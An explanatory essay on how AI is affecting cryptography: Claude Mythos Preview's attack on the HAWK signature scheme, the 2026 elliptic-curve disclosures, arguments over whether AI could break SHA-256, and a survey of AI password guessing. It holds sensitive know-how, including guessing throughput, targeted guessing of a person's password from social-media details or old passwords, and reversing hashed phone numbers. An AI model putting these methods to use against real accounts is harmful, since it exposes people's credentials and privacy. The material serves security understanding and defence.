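### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme and a candidate for an additional NIST standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that roughly halves its effective key length. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, together with the improved attack on reduced AES.

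HAWK relies on the difficulty of working out how one description of a lattice fits onto another. The attack uses an automorphism, a way of moving a lattice that leaves it looking the same, like turning a square grid by 90 degrees. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable automorphism could attack such a scheme. They hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently, and Mythos found that it did.

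According to Anthropic, several copies of the model searched for the attack together. Two of them examined the key idea. One soon rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly advised on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

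For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a test, the expected work needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The attack on this version runs in a few hours, so anyone can check it by picking a key and seeing whether the program recovers it. The attack still takes exponential time against the larger versions meant for real use, and remains impractical there.

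The designers could have restored the security by doubling the key size, but that would have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. They withdrew it the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST still listed it as a candidate that day. A hash function is easier to repair because its designers can add steps without slowing it much.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* calls it worrying that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly than people had, which suggests that other public-key schemes may have weaknesses of the same kind. People had also found such weaknesses without AI. They showed that SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's competition, could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

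### The lattice papers of 30 November

The four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November concern the post-quantum standards themselves. The quantum attack in one of them applies to certain structured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judged that threatening today's systems this way would take quantum resources "of astronomical proportions". The papers don't improve any attack that runs on ordinary computers, and they don't weaken schemes based on unstructured lattices. (Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

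Anthropic shared the results with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. The company said the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The concern is again the extra structure that makes the keys short.

Cryptographers disagree about how much attention this result deserved. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, calls it completely theoretical and finds it somewhat reassuring, because the AI companies are evidently attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this was the best they had found. The argument has some force, but it holds only if the companies publish their best results, and within days it emerged that they were withholding others.

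### What the companies and agencies disclosed in December

On 2 December the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies assessed that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

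The agencies didn't specify the kind of weakness, and some reporters connected the warning with the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented it as a response to them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that the warning and the papers were unrelated. According to their joint statement, researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately, and the post-quantum standards aren't affected because they use different mathematics. The weaknesses "have always existed" in the mathematics, so they aren't programming errors.

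The agencies haven't named an affected algorithm either. The companies have restricted access to the findings and plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

### What Valsorda infers about elliptic curves

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded on 2 December that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred this from a list of methods that the NSA told organisations to look for in their systems, and the agency has not confirmed his conclusion. The list includes key agreement and ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve signature method, on every curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. It also includes EdDSA, another signature method that mostly uses curves of about 256 bits, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about that size.

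RSA is not on the list. For systems that can't adopt post-quantum signatures yet, the NSA suggests P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies reported no advance in building quantum ones.

But the list may only restate old policy. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA's guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. A similar list a year earlier would also have included P-256.

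A footnote in the advisory is stronger evidence for Valsorda's reading. The NSA accepts that some older systems may still need 2,048-bit RSA, which its earlier rules for these networks also excluded. It makes no similar allowance for P-256 in the passages Valsorda quotes, although P-256 has a nominal security of 128 bits and 2,048-bit RSA only about 112. If the NSA were concerned only with nominal strength, it would have no reason to prefer RSA here.

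The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting the P-256 keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for the identity of websites. Users who visit a site that depends on one of these keys will see a full-page warning. Google also urged website operators to replace their own P-256 keys. It mentioned increased urgency but no specific attack.

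### What the press reports and what remains unknown

Two days after the companies' statement, the New York Times reported that the weakness concerns elliptic-curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarises the report, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described "a serious mathematical attack" that Anthropic found in October and OpenAI largely reproduced in November. Some said the attack was not merely theoretical and needed no quantum computer. The companies declined to comment beyond their joint statement.

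One source told the newspaper that the problem seemed to affect only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography. That might mean 256-bit curves rather than larger ones, or curves that few systems use. The newspaper couldn't establish how severe the weakness is.

Bloomingbit, a financial news site, relayed a Financial Times report that the research did not break RSA-2048. The NSA's willingness to accept RSA as a stopgap is consistent with that report. But neither the agencies nor the companies have publicly said that RSA is safe, and Valsorda is planning in case attacks on it improve.

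The public still doesn't know which curves are affected, how much computing power an attack would take, or whether anyone else has found it. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that attacks would "continue to be the domain of national security", which suggests they are expensive. Valsorda thinks the phrase "immediate and widespread" is compatible with an attack that only a few organisations can currently afford.

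An attack on elliptic curves would also harm systems whose hash functions are secure. Bitcoin, for example, uses SHA-256 to link its blocks but a 256-bit elliptic curve to sign payments. A thief who could compute private keys from public ones could spend other people's coins without breaking SHA-256. Many Bitcoin addresses are digests of public keys, so the hash function protects their coins until the owner reveals the key, which spending requires.

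An attacker can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. By contrast, most collision attacks on a hash function threaten only documents signed after the attack becomes possible.

This is why Valsorda puts key agreement first. A widely available hybrid method combines an elliptic curve, X25519, with ML-KEM, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The NSA previously advised against such combinations but now accepts this one, apparently because so much software already supports it.

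### What the disclosures imply for hashing

SLH-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that rests on hash functions alone, shows that signatures, unlike public-key encryption, don't need a trapdoor.

Leslie Lamport proposed the basic idea in the 1970s. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two random secrets in advance and publishes their digests. The signer then reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and check that the result matches the published digest, but a forger who wants to sign the other bit has to find a preimage of the other digest. Signing a 256-bit digest takes 256 such pairs.

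Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message. Merkle showed how to combine many sets in a tree by hashing their public keys in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single digest remains. That digest serves as the public key for all of them. SLH-DSA uses refinements of Lamport's method and arranges its keys in several layers of these trees. It has so many keys that the signer can pick one at random without recording which have been used.

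Doing without structure makes signatures larger. SLH-DSA's public keys take only 32 to 64 bytes, but its signatures take about 8,000 to 50,000. Regenscheid gives 2,420 bytes for a signature from the smallest version of the lattice-based ML-DSA and 384 bytes for one from 3,072-bit RSA.

The companies did not mention hash functions. We can infer from their assurance about the post-quantum standards that their findings include no practical preimage attack on SHA-256, but we cannot rule out a better way to find collisions. SLH-DSA is designed not to rely on collision resistance, so such an attack could leave the scheme intact. The companies also described only the weaknesses they had chosen to disclose.

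An attack on the predecessor of SLH-DSA has already shown one limit of SHA-256. In 2022 Ray Perlner, John Kelsey and David Cooper of NIST found that the versions meant to offer 256-bit security fell about 40 bits short when they used SHA-256, because a forger could exploit the way SHA-256 chains its blocks together. The designers switched parts of the scheme to SHA-512. The attack would still take more than 2^200 operations, and it did not break the compression function.

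The NSA's advice is consistent with the companies' statement. The passages Valsorda quotes concern key agreement, signatures and certificates, and Otto describes the task as an inventory of public-key algorithms. Neither Valsorda nor Otto reports any warning about a hash function.

The NSA's requirement that national security systems use SHA-384 or SHA-512 is years older than the December disclosures, so it is not a response to them. The rule appears in the agency's list of approved methods (NSA, 2024), which Stern (2026) presented again in March, with no major changes expected. The agency wants a large margin throughout these systems, and SHA-384 offers 192 bits of security against collisions, compared with 128 for SHA-256. For signing firmware, the same list recommends LMS, a hash-based signature method, in a version that uses SHA-256 and keeps only 192 bits of each digest.

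## Would a far more capable AI find a shortcut?

A far more capable AI might well find a practical collision attack on SHA-256, but a practical preimage attack looks much less likely. Nobody can prove either judgement. Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, has made the most detailed case that AI will find neither attack. On 31 July 2026, three days after Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES, Aumasson predicted that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. Most of Aumasson's reasons would apply to any kind of AI, but each has a weak point.

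### The overall construction

A hash function consists of a scrambling core and a rule for applying it to long messages. Aumasson considers the rules in common use secure, partly because of proofs about them. SHA-3, for example, mixes each message block into one part of a large state and never outputs the other part. Cryptographers have proved that if the core behaves like a randomly chosen permutation, an attacker who makes far fewer than 2^256 queries gains almost nothing over attacking an ideal hash function.

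The chain of blocks in SHA-256 is older and has a weaker guarantee. It makes second preimages of very long files easier to find, and it left an early version of the signature scheme SLH-DSA about 40 bits short of its intended strength. An AI might discover more side effects of this kind. In the benchmark by Fluri and colleagues, the models broke the cipher SpoC by exploiting a flaw in how it used its core, not in the core itself.

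To find a collision, though, an AI would have to break the compression function's 64 steps, because the proof about the chain shows that every SHA-256 collision contains a collision in that function.

### Mathematics and muddle

SHA-256's 64 steps have no known mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit. Designers of symmetric functions try to remove every pattern that would allow a simpler description of the computation than a list of its operations. The hash function BLAKE3 is a long sequence of XORs, additions and rotations, and Aumasson says "There's no other way to describe it." SHA-256 uses the same kinds of operation plus a few simple bitwise functions.

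In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) draws the same contrast using a remark by Ian Cassels, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Cassels called cryptography a mixture of mathematics and muddle, and warned that without the muddle "the mathematics can be used against you". RSA and elliptic curves contain a lot of mathematics, while AES and SHA-256 are mostly muddle.

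Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took a similar view in July. In a passage that Aumasson quotes, he compared designing symmetric cryptography to a farmer dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. He doubted that many more hours of raw intelligence would help anyone dig it out.

The hash function VSH, one of Aumasson's examples, shows how structure can help both designers and attackers. VSH uses arithmetic like RSA's, and its designers proved that finding collisions is as hard as a problem related to factoring. But the same arithmetic makes preimages easier to find.

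1. Assign a small prime to each bit of the message. For six bits, use 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.
2. Multiply the primes whose bits are 1. The message 111011 gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 11 × 13 = 4,290.
3. Divide by a fixed number, here 1,817, and keep the remainder. The digest is 656.

Trying every six-bit message would take 64 attempts. But the first three bits determine one factor of the product and the last three determine the other, so each factor has only eight possible values. The attacker lists the eight possible first factors, works out which first factor each second factor would need to give 656, and checks whether it is on the list. For a 128-bit message, this takes about 2^64 operations instead of 2^128. The best preimage attack on SHA-256 also splits the computation into two parts, but it covers only 47 of the 64 steps and reduces the work by less than half.

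A function can look random and still have a simple description that nobody has noticed. A shift register, for instance, is a row of bits that shifts one place at each step and fills the gap with the XOR of a few chosen bits. With 256 bits and well-chosen positions, its output does not repeat for 2^256 − 1 steps and passes many tests for randomness. Yet the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, from 1969, can work out the complete rule from 512 bits of output.

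Cryptographers know how to look for that pattern, and SHA-256 doesn't have it, but they can't test for patterns nobody has thought of. In principle, anyone could write each bit of a digest as a formula of the input bits that uses only XOR and AND. Aumasson says such formulas are "expected to have no remarkable structure". For a 256-bit input, a formula without structure would have about 2^255 terms, so nobody can write it out and check it for structure.

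How muddled a hash function looks may also depend on who is studying it. Wang's team built its path through SHA-1 by hand, but people had almost no hope of finding paths through SHA-256 until they had programs to keep track of the conditions. An AI might be able to use a description too long for any person to hold in mind.

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the idea that mathematical structure gives an attacker more to exploit than muddled mixing does. The new attack on seven-round AES uses the reciprocals in the S-box, the most mathematical part of the cipher, and SHA-256 has no S-box. The largest AI improvements in attacks on SHA-256 came from handling its conditions more efficiently, and they reach only 39 steps.

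### Familiar attacks and slow experiments

Aumasson next argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric functions are forms of differential cryptanalysis, including those based on a difference that can never occur. Since researchers have studied this family of attacks thoroughly, Aumasson thinks language models are unlikely to discover entirely new classes of attack.

But researchers have missed a whole class of attacks before. Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis only in the early 1990s. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of the cipher DES, revealed that the team had known about it since 1974 and kept it secret. For more than fifteen years, a list of published attacks would have left out the most important one.

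An AI might not need a new class of attack. Wang's team broke SHA-1 with differential cryptanalysis, an existing technique, by dropping restrictions that earlier researchers had placed on the differential paths.

Differential cryptanalysis also relies heavily on experiments. Cryptanalysts often measure a bias in a shortened function without understanding its cause, then infer that a longer version has a smaller bias that would take too many samples to measure. Aumasson claims that having to design, run and interpret these experiments makes the task harder for a language model, but he doesn't claim that a language model can't do it.

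This seems the weakest of the reasons. Running thousands of tedious experiments suits a machine better than a person, and the agents that attacked Keccak cost less than $1,000 in model use. But intelligence does not reduce the computation each measurement needs. Detecting a bias of 2^−10 in one output bit takes about a million samples, while a bias of 2^−50 takes about 2^100, which would keep hardware as fast as the Bitcoin network busy for 39 years. Like human researchers, an AI would have to infer the biases that are too small to measure from the larger ones.

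### What decades of scrutiny are worth

Aumasson also points out that these designs have survived thousands of hours of cryptanalysis, most of it unpublished because it failed. Published attacks partly reflect failure too, because cryptanalysts who fail to break a full function can still publish an attack on one more round than last time, as he observes in *Too Much Crypto*.

Ten thousand hours of work would take one person about five years full-time, but ten thousand copies of an AI model could do it in an hour, though not necessarily with the same skill. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, so they may accomplish less in those hours than independent researchers would. Even so, Anthropic's model needed only about 60 hours to weaken HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review.

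The history of SHA-256 also suggests that progress can stall for lack of effort. The best collision attack stayed at 31 steps from 2013 until 2026, then reached 39 within a year as a few small teams improved their automated search and some began to use AI. The function had not changed, so the long pause was partly because so few people were working on it.

The public record may also omit successes. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, an article mainly about public-key encryption, predicts that intelligence agencies would keep such results secret. IBM similarly kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years.

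AI has settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for far longer than SHA-256 has existed. A counterexample found with AI in 2026 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. Aumasson replies that such "actual math problems" have a kind of structure that symmetric ciphers lack. Cook adds that proving a widely believed conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't break any encryption, because an attack requires a new idea rather than confirmation of an old one.

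Cook's point doesn't apply to every result. The Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm were both new objects that long-standing conjectures had ruled out. The algorithm is faster than the exponential-time hypothesis allowed, though it does not run in polynomial time. A practical attack on SHA-256 would be another such object.

Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the messaging app Signal, argues that language models do well by connecting specialities that no single person knows. His comment, quoted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), suggests that AI is most likely to find shortcuts where people have missed such connections. Factoring is so famous that anyone who made a relevant advance in another field would probably have noticed the connection, so fewer opportunities remain. SHA-256 is much less familiar to mathematicians, which leaves more room for missed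 connections. But so few branches of mathematics apply to its steps that there may be little to connect.

### Green's pessimism and Schneier's reply

By October Green was more worried. Schneier (2026) describes, in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, a "rather pessimistic series of posts" in which Green discussed the potential for AI to vastly outperform people at attacking both symmetric and public-key ciphers. In a July post, Green had already allowed that AI might eventually make real progress against symmetric ciphers with entirely new techniques, but saw no sign yet of the intuition they would require.

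Schneier answered that he was more optimistic because he had "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do". On 30 November he explained that designers already assume breakthroughs will happen, so a result can be a major surprise within the field without exposing any real traffic. He also expected AI to do best against designs with a lot of mathematics relative to muddle, so he considered public-key methods more vulnerable than ciphers and hash functions. Of the public-key methods, he ranked the new lattice systems as the easiest targets, followed by elliptic curves and then RSA.

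Three days later, Schneier (2026) reported in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a reliable source had told him the elliptic curve P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected, and that other things were safe for now. If the source is right, the break was mathematical, as Schneier had predicted, but it was not in the lattice systems he thought most exposed.

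Schneier's confidence in muddle goes back to a 2018 essay about aliens with superior mathematics. In it, he imagined a version of AES with 512-bit blocks and keys and 128 rounds, about nine times as many rounds as the strongest standard version. He wrote that no computer built from ordinary matter would ever break it unless mathematics is "fundamentally different than our current understanding".

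SHA-256 has no such margin. Aumasson quotes Schneier's 2009 rule of thumb that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as can be broken. In 2020 the best collision attack on SHA-256 covered 31 steps, so its 64 steps were just above the minimum of 62. The attack on 39 steps raises that minimum to 78.

Adding steps to SHA-256 would take little extra computing time. Another 64 steps would add about a third of a second to hashing a one-gibibyte file, at the speed that Porechna and colleagues measured on an Apple processor. But the result would be a different function, and software everywhere would have to switch to it. Schneier's argument therefore supports the claim that people will always be able to build a secure hash function more strongly than it supports the claim that SHA-256 will stay secure.

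Aumasson and Schneier both expect symmetric cryptography to survive, but they disagree about the value of extra rounds. *Too Much Crypto explained* compares large security margins to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. Aumasson would cut rounds from AES, while Schneier wanted to raise the number from 10 to 16 for 128-bit keys. If Green's fears are justified, removing rounds now would be a bad mistake.

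One design that Aumasson describes shows how hard it is to judge a smaller margin. Kravatte, from the team behind SHA-3, at first used only four or six rounds of the Keccak permutation at a time, compared with 24 in SHA-3. It aimed for 128-bit security, but cryptanalysts found attacks that seemed to need less work than that. (Aumasson questions whether they count as real breaks.)

Their arguments also suggest what would change each person's mind. Aumasson makes an exception for hash functions with an algebraic design, such as Poseidon, so discovering a hidden algebraic description of SHA-256 would undermine his case. Cook and Green, in different ways, would both look for new ideas. Schneier would need a reason to think that adding rounds no longer helps.

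### A million cryptanalysts for a century

An AI that could do the work of a million expert cryptanalysts for a hundred years would contribute 100 million expert-years. If people have spent 1,000 expert-years on SHA-256 so far, which is probably an overestimate, the AI would multiply the total effort by about 100,000, or about 17 doublings.

This case undermines the argument from scrutiny, because decades of failed attacks would be a tiny fraction of the new effort. It also weakens the arguments about experiments and new classes of attack, since a million experts could run any experiment they had the resources for and follow up every odd idea.

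The chance of success depends on how likely each doubling of total effort is to produce a break, which nobody knows. If every doubling has a 2% chance, 17 doublings give about a 29% chance overall. If every doubling has a 10% chance, the overall chance is about 83%. If SHA-256 has no shortcut, the chance is zero regardless of effort.

The experts would need a much smaller breakthrough to find collisions than to find preimages. Hardware as fast as the Bitcoin network can compute about 2^95 hashes in a year. To finish in that time, they would have to cut the work for a collision from 2^128 hashes by a factor of about 2^33, and the work for a preimage from 2^256 hashes by a factor of about 2^161.

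The history of MD5 gives an idea of what is realistic. Cryptanalysts reduced the work of finding an MD5 collision by a factor of about 2^48, but Sasaki and Aoki's preimage attack saved a factor of only about 2^4.6, and later work has added little. Aumasson expects that nobody will ever break MD5's preimage resistance in practice, even though its collision resistance was broken long ago. A reduction like the one for MD5 collisions would be enough to find SHA-256 collisions, but finding preimages would require an advance unlike any in the history of the field.

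### A practical algorithm for NP

Suppose an AI has proved P = NP by finding a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT that is fast enough to use. An attacker could write SHA-256 as a list of 3-SAT conditions and run the algorithm on it. This would undermine the argument from muddle, because the algorithm would not need the list to have any helpful structure. The record of failed cryptanalysis would also become irrelevant, since none of those cryptanalysts had such an algorithm.

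The algorithm would have to be very efficient to be practical. A circuit for SHA-256 on one block has roughly 100,000 gates, and each gate adds about one variable and three or four conditions to the list. The table shows how long a supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second would take to find a preimage if the number of steps were exactly a power of n, the number of variables.

| Steps needed | Steps for n = 100,000 | Time |
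|---|---|---|
| n^4 | 10^20 | Under 2 minutes |
| n^5 | 10^25 | 4 months |
| n^6 | 10^30 | 32,000 years |

More rounds would help far less against such an algorithm than Schneier expects. Doubling the number of rounds in SHA-256 would double n, so the n^4 attack would take 16 times as long, or about 27 minutes. Designers would have to use about 75 times as many rounds to make the attack take a century, and that would make hashing about 75 times slower for everyone.

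For secret messages, people could still fall back on the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the result with any amount of computation, because every message of that length is equally consistent with it. Schneier found some reason for optimism in this in a 2018 essay, although having to carry the keys around would make one-time pads unusable for most purposes. Hashing has no such fallback, because any public function that shortens its input has collisions, and this AI could find them.

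Very few theorists expect such an algorithm to exist. A million cryptanalysts would do more of the work people already do. For this AI to succeed, most theorists would have to be wrong about P and NP, and the algorithm would also have to be fast.

### Does complexity limit AI in general?

Some writers take the security of cryptography as a sign that computational complexity will limit everything AI does. Pebblebed's essay argues that hardness, unlike "intelligence", has a technical definition that can be used to prove limits. Complexity theory classifies problems by how hard they are for the best possible method on any ordinary computer, so its results don't depend on how clever the solver is.

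In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye writes, "If P≠NP, that holds for every possible reasoner." A superintelligence may have better rules of thumb for scheduling or planning, but it can't change how fast the difficulty of those problems grows with their size. Raye also concedes that an AI could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge without reaching any such limit, by using existing computers more effectively.

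*Complexity no Bar to AI* goes further and rejects the argument for a low ceiling. According to that argument, most important tasks are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, and a slight advantage brings only a slight reward. The essay disputes each step. For example, chess and Go are computationally hard when generalised to boards of any size, yet machines play both far better than people. They don't play perfectly, but they only have to beat their opponents. A small advantage can also decide a whole contest and so bring a large reward.

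The essay lists several ways to get around a hard problem. Most of them fail against a hash function.

| Way around | Everyday example | Against a SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a nearly right answer | A delivery route slightly longer than the shortest | A message with nearly the right digest fails the check |
| Rely on easier cases | Most real planning problems are easier than the worst ones | No easy digests are known, unless the input was guessable |
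| Use a specialised method | Sorting numbers faster than items in general | Requires a weakness in SHA-256's own steps |
| Use faster hardware | Chips built for one task | A thousandfold gain saves 10 bits out of 256 |
| Change the problem | Barcodes on a warehouse floor, so that robots need not see well | Steal the password instead of inverting its digest |

Pebblebed is therefore right that some problems can resist any intelligence, if they are as hard as they seem. But hash functions are a poor model for the rest of the world, because people designed them to defeat every partial solution. An AI that runs a company or plans a military campaign can do very well with partial solutions. Pebblebed's proposal to confine AI with hard problems works only if the AI can't change the problem. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out, the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important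 parts of a system's security.

### Why a near miss gives no hint

Inverting a hash function is unusually hard because a wrong guess does not reveal how close it was. A padlock with four dials, for example, has 10,000 combinations. If it clicks when a dial is right, a thief can set the dials one at a time and open it in at most 40 tries. Without the click, the thief may have to try all 10,000.

SHA-256 is designed to give no hint of how close a wrong guess is. A password guess with one wrong letter produces a digest that differs from the target in about 128 of its 256 bits, and so does a guess with every letter wrong. Most methods by which machines improve, including neural network training, rely on feedback about which of two attempts was better.

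Bitcoin mining is a large, well-funded test of whether a shortcut exists. At current rates, miners make about 2^79 attempts to find each block, and the winning digest begins with about 79 zero bits. That digest is a near miss for the all-zero digest, and the network finds one about every ten minutes. If a near miss helped at all in finding a better one, a miner could use it to earn more with the same electricity. The best-known trick, AsicBoost, only reuses part of the calculation between attempts, which saves about a fifth of the work.

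An attacker can measure partial progress against shortened versions of SHA-256. With 16 steps, the attacker can set the state to its target one word at a time. Later steps use message words computed from the first 16, so the attacker can no longer choose each word freely. Much of cryptanalysis consists of finding ways to meet an attack's conditions one at a time instead of all at once. To find a practical preimage for the full function, an AI would need a measure of progress that still works after 64 steps, and no published attack provides one.

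## Guessable inputs and misused hash functions

An attacker doesn't need a weakness in SHA-256 if the input is easy to guess. Suppose a company tries to anonymise its customers by replacing each ten-digit phone number with its SHA-256 digest. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, computes about 27 billion SHA-256 digests a second, so an attacker could use one to hash all ten billion possible numbers in under half a second, then match the results to the company's list. A longer digest wouldn't help, because there would still be only ten billion phone numbers to try.

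Intelligence can't help an attacker guess a random input, but most people choose passwords in predictable ways. An attacker who understands their habits can try the likely passwords first.

### Entropy and guessing order

Entropy measures the uncertainty of an input in bits. If the possible inputs have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

When all N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log2 N bits. A random eight-character password drawn from the 95 characters on a standard keyboard is one of 95^8 possibilities, so it has 52.6 bits of entropy.

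Entropy is an average, so it can mislead when some choices are much more popular than others. Suppose half the users of a website choose "123456" and the other half use random 128-bit keys. An attacker will get into half the accounts with the first guess and never get into the rest, but the entropy is 65 bits, which suggests decades of work for a graphics card.

Guess rank is a better measure of a password's strength. The attacker lists passwords from most to least likely, and a password's rank r is its position on the list. *Watch and Crack* (2026), a study of stealing passwords by filming people as they type, expresses strength as log2 r. Nobody can beat the list that follows the true probabilities, which limits how much intelligence can help even in password guessing.

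Tests in *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) let us estimate the rank of a typical password. Within 500 million guesses, the best guessing program found 60% of the test passwords from RockYou, a gaming service that leaked 32 million passwords in 2009. The table gives the time one RTX 5090 needs to hash all the candidates.

| Input | Candidates to try | Bits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
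| Typical human password | 5 × 10^8 | 29 | 0.02 seconds |
| Random, 8 characters | 6.6 × 10^15 | 52.6 | 2.8 days |
| Random, 16 characters | 4.4 × 10^31 | 105 | 52 trillion years |
| Random 256-bit key | 1.2 × 10^77 | 256 | 1.4 × 10^59 years |

Knowing how people choose passwords makes a typical one about 13 million times easier to find than eight random characters. A thousand graphics cards could try every random eight-character password in about four minutes.

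### How AI models guess passwords

Much of this knowledge is already in ordinary cracking tools. Hashcat, the best-known one, takes a list of words and applies human-written rules, such as adding digits or changing "password" to "p4s5w0rd". AI models instead learn such habits from leaked passwords. Most of the successful ones work like language models, predicting one character at a time. After "iloveyo", for example, the model gives "u" a high probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the characters gives the probability of the whole password.

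An early model, PassGAN, used two neural networks, one to generate passwords and one to distinguish them from real ones. Hitaj (2017) reported in *PassGAN* that the model surpassed both rule-based tools and the best machine-learning tools of the time. But when Corrias and colleagues compared six models under the same conditions, PassGAN found 12% of the RockYou test passwords, while FLA, a neural network from 2016, found 60%.

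In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) tested whether knowledge of ordinary language helps a model guess passwords. They took GPT-2, a small language model already trained on web text, and trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. They then tested it on 2.4 million others of up to ten characters.

| Guesser | Anand and colleagues, 10^7 guesses | Anand and colleagues, 10^8 guesses | Corrias and colleagues, 5 × 10^8 guesses |
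|---|---|---|---|
| PassGAN | 2.0% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| Hashcat | 4.7% | not reported | not shown here |
| PassGPT (trained only on passwords) | 4.3% | 19.4% | 48.9% |
| PassGPT+ | 5.7% | 22.5% | not tested |
| FLA | not tested | not tested | 60.5% |

Both tests count each different password once, however many people use it, so they understate the share of accounts an attacker could open. PassGPT+ also guessed 17.7% of a set of passwords leaked in 2020, so people's habits had changed little in eleven years.

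PassGPT+ has a modest advantage over hand-written rules. It found 22% more passwords than Hashcat with ten million guesses, but slightly fewer with 100,000. Anand and colleagues give no Hashcat result for 100 million guesses, where their model did best, and they left FLA out of the comparison. PassGPT+ is larger than PassGPT and had more training, so the language patterns it learned may not explain all of its lead over PassGPT.

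Corrias and colleagues compared Hashcat with AI models on eight password leaks. Hashcat beat every model except FLA on the two smallest leaks. It fell behind on the larger ones, but the test put it at a disadvantage there. The researchers counted only its first 500 million guesses, and Hashcat applies every rule to one word before moving to the next, so it never reached much of the word list. A real attacker would choose fewer rules to get through more of the list.

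Larger language models can also guess passwords. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) presented PassLLM, a method for training such models on leaked passwords. In *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing* (2026), Mazin, Zorin and colleagues had other AI models rewrite PassLLM's instructions, which raised its success rate on a RockYou test set from 2.02% to 8.48% with 20,000 guesses. They chose the best instructions using the same test set, which inflates the final figure. But the first rewrite in one run already reached 8%, so most of the gain is probably real.

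### Guessing one person's password

AI helps an attacker more when the attacker knows something about the victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that a language model could collect personal details from social media and then guess the passwords most likely for that person. Given such details, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 attempts, depending on the dataset.

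Attackers can also use an old password to guess a current one. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) presents a model that takes a person's password from one site and guesses the different password they use on another. For example, it can guess "Bear03" from "Shark0301", although the two share few characters, because they follow the same pattern. Within 100 guesses, it succeeded for 25.4% of ordinary users and 10.3% of security-conscious ones. Many people use exactly the same password on both sites, which makes the attack even easier.

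These advantages largely disappear when a password is random. *DECKER* (2026), a study of reconstructing what people type, found that language models improved recovery by 8 to 12 percentage points for human-like passwords but by at most 2 to 3 for random strings.

### Inflated claims

Reports about AI password guessing often overstate the results. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, says that adding PassGAN's guesses to Hashcat's matched 51% to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) says the combination matched 51% to 73% of all passwords, compared with 17.67% for Hashcat alone. Matching 51% to 73% more passwords than 17.67% would bring the total to only 27% to 31%. Some improvement is also expected because the combined list contains more guesses.

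Conventional tools get inflated figures too. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to strengthen old password systems, reports that rule-based attacks recovered 86.5% of passwords on average. In one test, they recovered every password within a minute using 64 rules. That suggests the test passwords were unusually easy, so these figures may not apply to users in general.

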